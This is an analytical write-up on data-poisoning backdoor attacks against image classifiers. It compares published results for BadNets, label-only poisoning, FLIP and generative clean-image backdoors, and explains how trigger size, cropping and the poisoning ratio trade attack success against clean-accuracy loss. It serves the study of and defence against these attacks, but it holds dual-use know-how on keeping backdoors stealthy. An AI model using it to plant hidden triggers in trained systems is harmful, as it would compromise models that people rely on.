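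Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, measured the effect of wrong labels alone. They relabelled randomly chosen CIFAR-10 trucks as deer, with no trigger in the training set, and trained ResNet-32 ten times at each setting. They then added a faint wave pattern to the test trucks and counted how many the network classified as deer. The clean network scored 92.38%.

| Trucks relabelled | Share of all trucks | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Test trucks called deer (%) |
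|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 91.71 | 0.67 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 90.95 | 1.43 | 16.2 |
| 1,500 | 30% | 90.04 | 2.34 | 23.0 |
| 2,500 | 50% | 87.64 | 4.74 | 42.9 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 82.97 | 9.41 | 94.9 |

An ideal classifier would call hardly any trucks deer until half of the training trucks were mislabelled. The real network behaves much more like the copying classifier. With 30% of training trucks mislabelled, it gets 23% of test trucks wrong, and since trucks make up a tenth of the test set, those mistakes account for almost the whole drop in clean accuracy. The last row shows the loss of an entire class, as with the clean-label attacks at a 10% ratio.

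Jha and colleagues also relabelled images from all nine other classes, choosing those whose pixels best matched the wave pattern. Clean accuracy fell by 0.48 points with 1% of all labels changed, 1.07 with 2%, 3.51 with 5% and 7.58 with 10%. Among the trucks, choosing images by their pixels lowered accuracy about as much as choosing them at random. An attack that altered 10% of CIFAR-10 with a trigger the network failed to detect might therefore reduce clean accuracy by seven or eight points.

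### Making the patch bigger

Wu and colleagues trained BadNets models with white squares from one to five pixels wide, presumably at a 10% poisoning ratio. The table gives clean accuracy, with the attack success rate in brackets, both in percent.

| Width of square | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | GTSRB, PreAct-ResNet18 | GTSRB, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.90 | 91.38 | 98.46 | 95.84 |
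| 1 pixel | 88.81 (64.6) | 85.79 (76.4) | 95.97 (92.3) | 96.17 (89.0) |
| 2 pixels | 90.20 (90.2) | 87.26 (93.8) | 96.83 (94.0) | 95.20 (93.5) |
| 3 pixels | 91.32 (95.0) | 88.75 (95.8) | 97.56 (94.8) | 96.14 (94.5) |
| 4 pixels | 92.12 (96.9) | 89.50 (96.7) | 97.31 (96.8) | 94.35 (96.4) |
| 5 pixels | 93.24 (97.9) | 89.87 (97.0) | 97.85 (97.5) | 95.77 (96.4) |

On CIFAR-10, a larger square improves both clean accuracy and attack success on both networks. With PreAct-ResNet18, the drop in clean accuracy shrinks from 5.09 points to 0.66, although the number of relabelled images presumably stays the same. The only disadvantage for the attacker is that a larger square is easier for a person to spot.

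With the one-pixel trigger, PreAct-ResNet18 classifies 64.6% of triggered images as the target class and 33.9% as their true class. When the trigger fails, the network nearly always classifies the image as it would a clean one, which fits the explanation.

Each figure comes from a single run, and all runs used the same seed. On PreAct-ResNet18, every step in the CIFAR-10 column is at least 0.8 points, about twice the largest difference that chance would normally produce between two runs. The last step on VGG-19 is 0.37 points, which could easily be due to chance.

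The pattern is weaker on road signs. PreAct-ResNet18 gains 1.88 points between the smallest and largest squares, with a slight reversal at four pixels, and VGG-19 shows no trend. GTSRB's images come from video, so the training set contains many nearly identical photographs of the same sign. A few wrong labels among them may be harder to memorise than a wrong label on a distinctive photograph of a dog.

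### What random cropping might do

Cropping during training could explain why the size of the patch matters so much. A common procedure for CIFAR-10 adds four blank pixels to each side of the picture and cuts out a random 32×32 window. This often removes a square that sits in the very corner. There are nine possible window positions in each direction, so for a square k pixels wide:

share of crops that keep part of the square = ((4 + k) ÷ 9)²

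Jha and colleagues put a patch in all four corners so that it would survive cropping. If BackdoorBench's networks trained on cropped pictures, which is unclear, the wrong-label results above roughly predict the drop. The prediction below interpolates linearly between the drops measured when labels were changed across all classes.

| Width of square | Crops that keep part of it | Training images mislabelled with no trigger left | Predicted drop | Drop, PreAct-ResNet18 | Drop, VGG-19 |
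|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 31% | 6.9% | 5.1 | 5.09 | 5.59 |
| 2 pixels | 44% | 5.6% | 4.0 | 3.70 | 4.12 |
| 3 pixels | 60% | 4.0% | 2.7 | 2.58 | 2.63 |
| 4 pixels | 79% | 2.1% | 1.2 | 1.78 | 1.88 |
| 5 pixels | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.66 | 1.51 |

The agreement is partly luck, because the prediction comes from a different network and a cropped picture loses its trigger on only some passes through the data. Still, it suggests how BadNets could work on 95% of test pictures, which are not cropped, and yet lower clean accuracy by 2.58 points. It also fits the drops of 0.66 and 1.51 points that remain at five pixels. These are only slightly larger than the blended attack's drops on the same two networks, 0.43 and 1.21 points, and no crop can remove that attack's trigger, a cartoon that covers the whole picture.

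If the networks were trained without cropping, the crop calculation would be irrelevant. The altered pictures may instead look like clean ones because the small square is hard to tell from a bright corner in an ordinary photograph.

### Testing the explanation on other attacks

Four of BackdoorBench's attacks change labels but not the training procedure. If missed triggers cause the loss of clean accuracy, the least successful of these attacks should reduce it most. On PreAct-ResNet18 at a 10% ratio, attack success falls and the loss grows at each step from the blended attack to LF, SSBA and BadNets. The order is the same at a 5% ratio, and on MobileNetV3-Large, lower success again goes with greater loss across all four attacks. VGG-19 is an exception, because LF reduces clean accuracy most there without being the least successful. But the three largest losses on that network are within about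 half a point of one another, so chance could have reordered them.

Unlike attacks that change labels, SIG leaves a correctly labelled picture even if the network misses the trigger, so the trigger's strength shouldn't affect clean accuracy. The frequency test supports this on VGG-19, as it did on PreAct-ResNet18. Attack success ranged from 41.6% to 99.5%, while clean accuracy stayed between 81.4% and 82.2%. The contrast with label-changing attacks is weaker than it could be because all these networks had probably already stopped recognising the target class.

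On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, a denser mask raised the input-aware attack's success rate from 89% to 96% but did not improve clean accuracy. The attack's training schedule could be hiding a small effect on clean accuracy.

Memorised wrong labels can't explain every drop either. In 2017, Chen and colleagues' faintest cartoon trigger lowered clean accuracy on faces by 2.24 points with only 0.19% of the training photographs altered. So few wrong labels should lower it by about 0.2 points at most. False alarms on ordinary faces are a better explanation for this drop.

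The poisoning ratio also affects how a network handles poisoned images. Wu and colleagues counted how often the network's prediction for a training image went from right to wrong between one training pass and the next. This often happened more to poisoned images than to clean ones at ratios of 0.1% and 0.5%, and less at 5% and 10%. The network seems to treat poisoned images as exceptions that are hard to learn when there are few of them, and to learn a rule when there are many.

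### All-to-all attacks

All-to-all attacks also relabel images, but they spread the new labels across every class instead of using just one. The published results suggest that this need not reduce clean accuracy when the trigger is clear. The all-to-all BadNets network on MNIST matched the clean network's accuracy, and Nguyen and Tran's all-to-all WaNet was at least as accurate on CIFAR-10 as their main all-to-one model.

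Relabelling many pictures is therefore not enough to lower clean accuracy. But both triggers worked well, so these results don't show what happens when the network misses the trigger. BackdoorBench uses only all-to-one attacks, and there seems to be no published patch-size test with all-to-all labels.

A clear trigger may not be enough to preserve clean accuracy if the new label is unpredictable. This could be why the yellow square on Gu and colleagues' road signs lowered clean accuracy more when each triggered sign had a random wrong label.

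### Attacks that alter no images

A clean-image attack changes only the labels of training pictures, so the poisoned images are clean. The attacker relabels pictures that share some natural feature, such as a colour cast, and later edits a picture to give it that feature.

Even a network that learns the rule perfectly will lose accuracy, because some ordinary test pictures also have the feature:

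expected drop ≈ share of test images from other classes that have the feature × clean accuracy on them

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) scores CIFAR-10 pictures by nine pixels in the bottom right corner and relabels the top 5% as the target class. ResNet-20 then assigned 89.9% of the test pictures that naturally scored this high to the target class. That is about 4% of all test pictures, so the attack probably lowered clean accuracy by nearly four points. The paper calls the fall in accuracy at higher poisoning ratios "quite slight" and shows it only in a plot.

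FLIP, an attack by Jha and colleagues, lets the attacker choose the trigger. The attacker trains an ordinary backdoored model and records how its weights change. A program then searches for labels on clean pictures that would push the weights in the same direction, and the attacker relabels the pictures for which the search most strongly favours a wrong class. In the main tests, FLIP attacks only one class, such as trucks.

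Accuracies, ratios and success rates are in percent, and drops are in points. The CIFAR-100 row appears to use the dataset's 20 broad categories.

| FLIP trigger | Dataset and network | Labels changed | Clean baseline | Backdoored accuracy | Drop | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 1 | 92.38 | 91.73 | 0.65 | 87.2 |
| Wave | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 2 | 92.38 | 90.68 | 1.70 | 99.4 |
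| Wave | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 3 | 92.38 | 89.87 | 2.51 | 99.8 |
| Four corner patches | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 1 | 92.52 | 91.59 | 0.93 | 99.6 |
| Three pixels | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 3 | 92.57 | 88.92 | 3.65 | 29.9 |
| Wave | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 3 | 93.00 | 90.44 | 2.56 | 69.5 |
| Wave | CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 3 | 78.96 | 76.64 | 2.32 | 95.2 |
| Wave | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.5 | 61.61 | 60.94 | 0.67 | 57.0 |

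With 1,500 changed labels, FLIP lowers clean accuracy by 2.51 points, and its wave trigger works 99.8% of the time. Relabelling 1,500 randomly chosen truck images lowers accuracy by almost as much, 2.34 points, but produces no useful backdoor. The wrong labels therefore cause most of the loss.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) supports this with a reproduction. Dey and Islam trained ResNet-32 with the same 3% of labels changed, and clean accuracy fell from 92.57% to 89.47%. They then deleted the 2,981 images whose labels fitted worst according to a vision model that had never seen the labels. After retraining, accuracy rose to 92.23% and the attack almost never worked. In a dog-to-cat version of the attack, deletion raised accuracy from 89.33% to 91.88%, but the backdoor still worked 24.3% of the time.

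Clean accuracy can also drop much more on the attacked class than on average. Xu and colleagues found that a FLIP model lost 1.7 points on average but 13.3 points on the attacked class. When they had FLIP attack every class, the overall drop was about four points.

### The clean-image method that reports less than one point

In November 2025, Xu and colleagues introduced Generative Clean-Image Backdoors (GCB), which looks for a natural feature that a network can learn from very few pictures. They train an image generator with a hidden on–off switch, alongside a second network that learns to detect the switch's setting from the picture. Another network penalises unnatural edits, and the generator also receives the true class to help keep the object recognisable. The feature it finds usually involves colour, or stroke thickness on MNIST.

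The attacker uses the second network to score real training pictures and relabels the highest-scoring ones. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker runs a picture through the generator with the switch on, which makes the feature stronger than it was in training.

Xu and colleagues tested GCB on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. They claim at least 90% attack success and a drop in clean accuracy of no more than one point on all six, after changing the labels of at most 0.5% of the images outside the target class. With 0.1% changed, they report an average drop of 0.2 points and a drop of 0.5 points for the worst-affected class.

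These figures are plausible, because a network that learned the rule perfectly would lose about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the pictures relabelled, and less than 0.1 points with 0.1% relabelled. At 0.1%, or 45 pictures, the attack still succeeded 98.5% of the time on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, success fell from 92.1% at 0.5% to 45.9% at 0.1%.

Many of the paper's other results use a 1% ratio, and at that ratio the claim doesn't hold for CIFAR-10. PreAct-ResNet18 scores 92.6% with the backdoor, 1.3 points below the paper's own clean score of 93.9%. The drop is still just over one point when measured against BackdoorBench's lower clean score of 93.65%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy drops 0.9 points, from 71.0% to 70.1%.

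For the other four datasets, the paper plots the accuracy drops but doesn't give the clean scores. On GTSRB, the backdoored network scores 95.9% at a 1% ratio, 2.2 points below the clean network in the 2024 BackdoorBench results from Wu and colleagues. That gap is large enough that the missing clean score matters, even though the BackdoorBench network isn't a matched baseline.

Xu and colleagues also list clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 93.2% for BadNets and 93.7% for the blended attack, presumably at the same 1% ratio. GCB lowers clean accuracy more than either, to 92.6%. Its success rate is higher, at 100% compared with 73.8% for BadNets and 94.1% for the blended attack, but its relabelled pictures have no added mark to distinguish them from ordinary test pictures.
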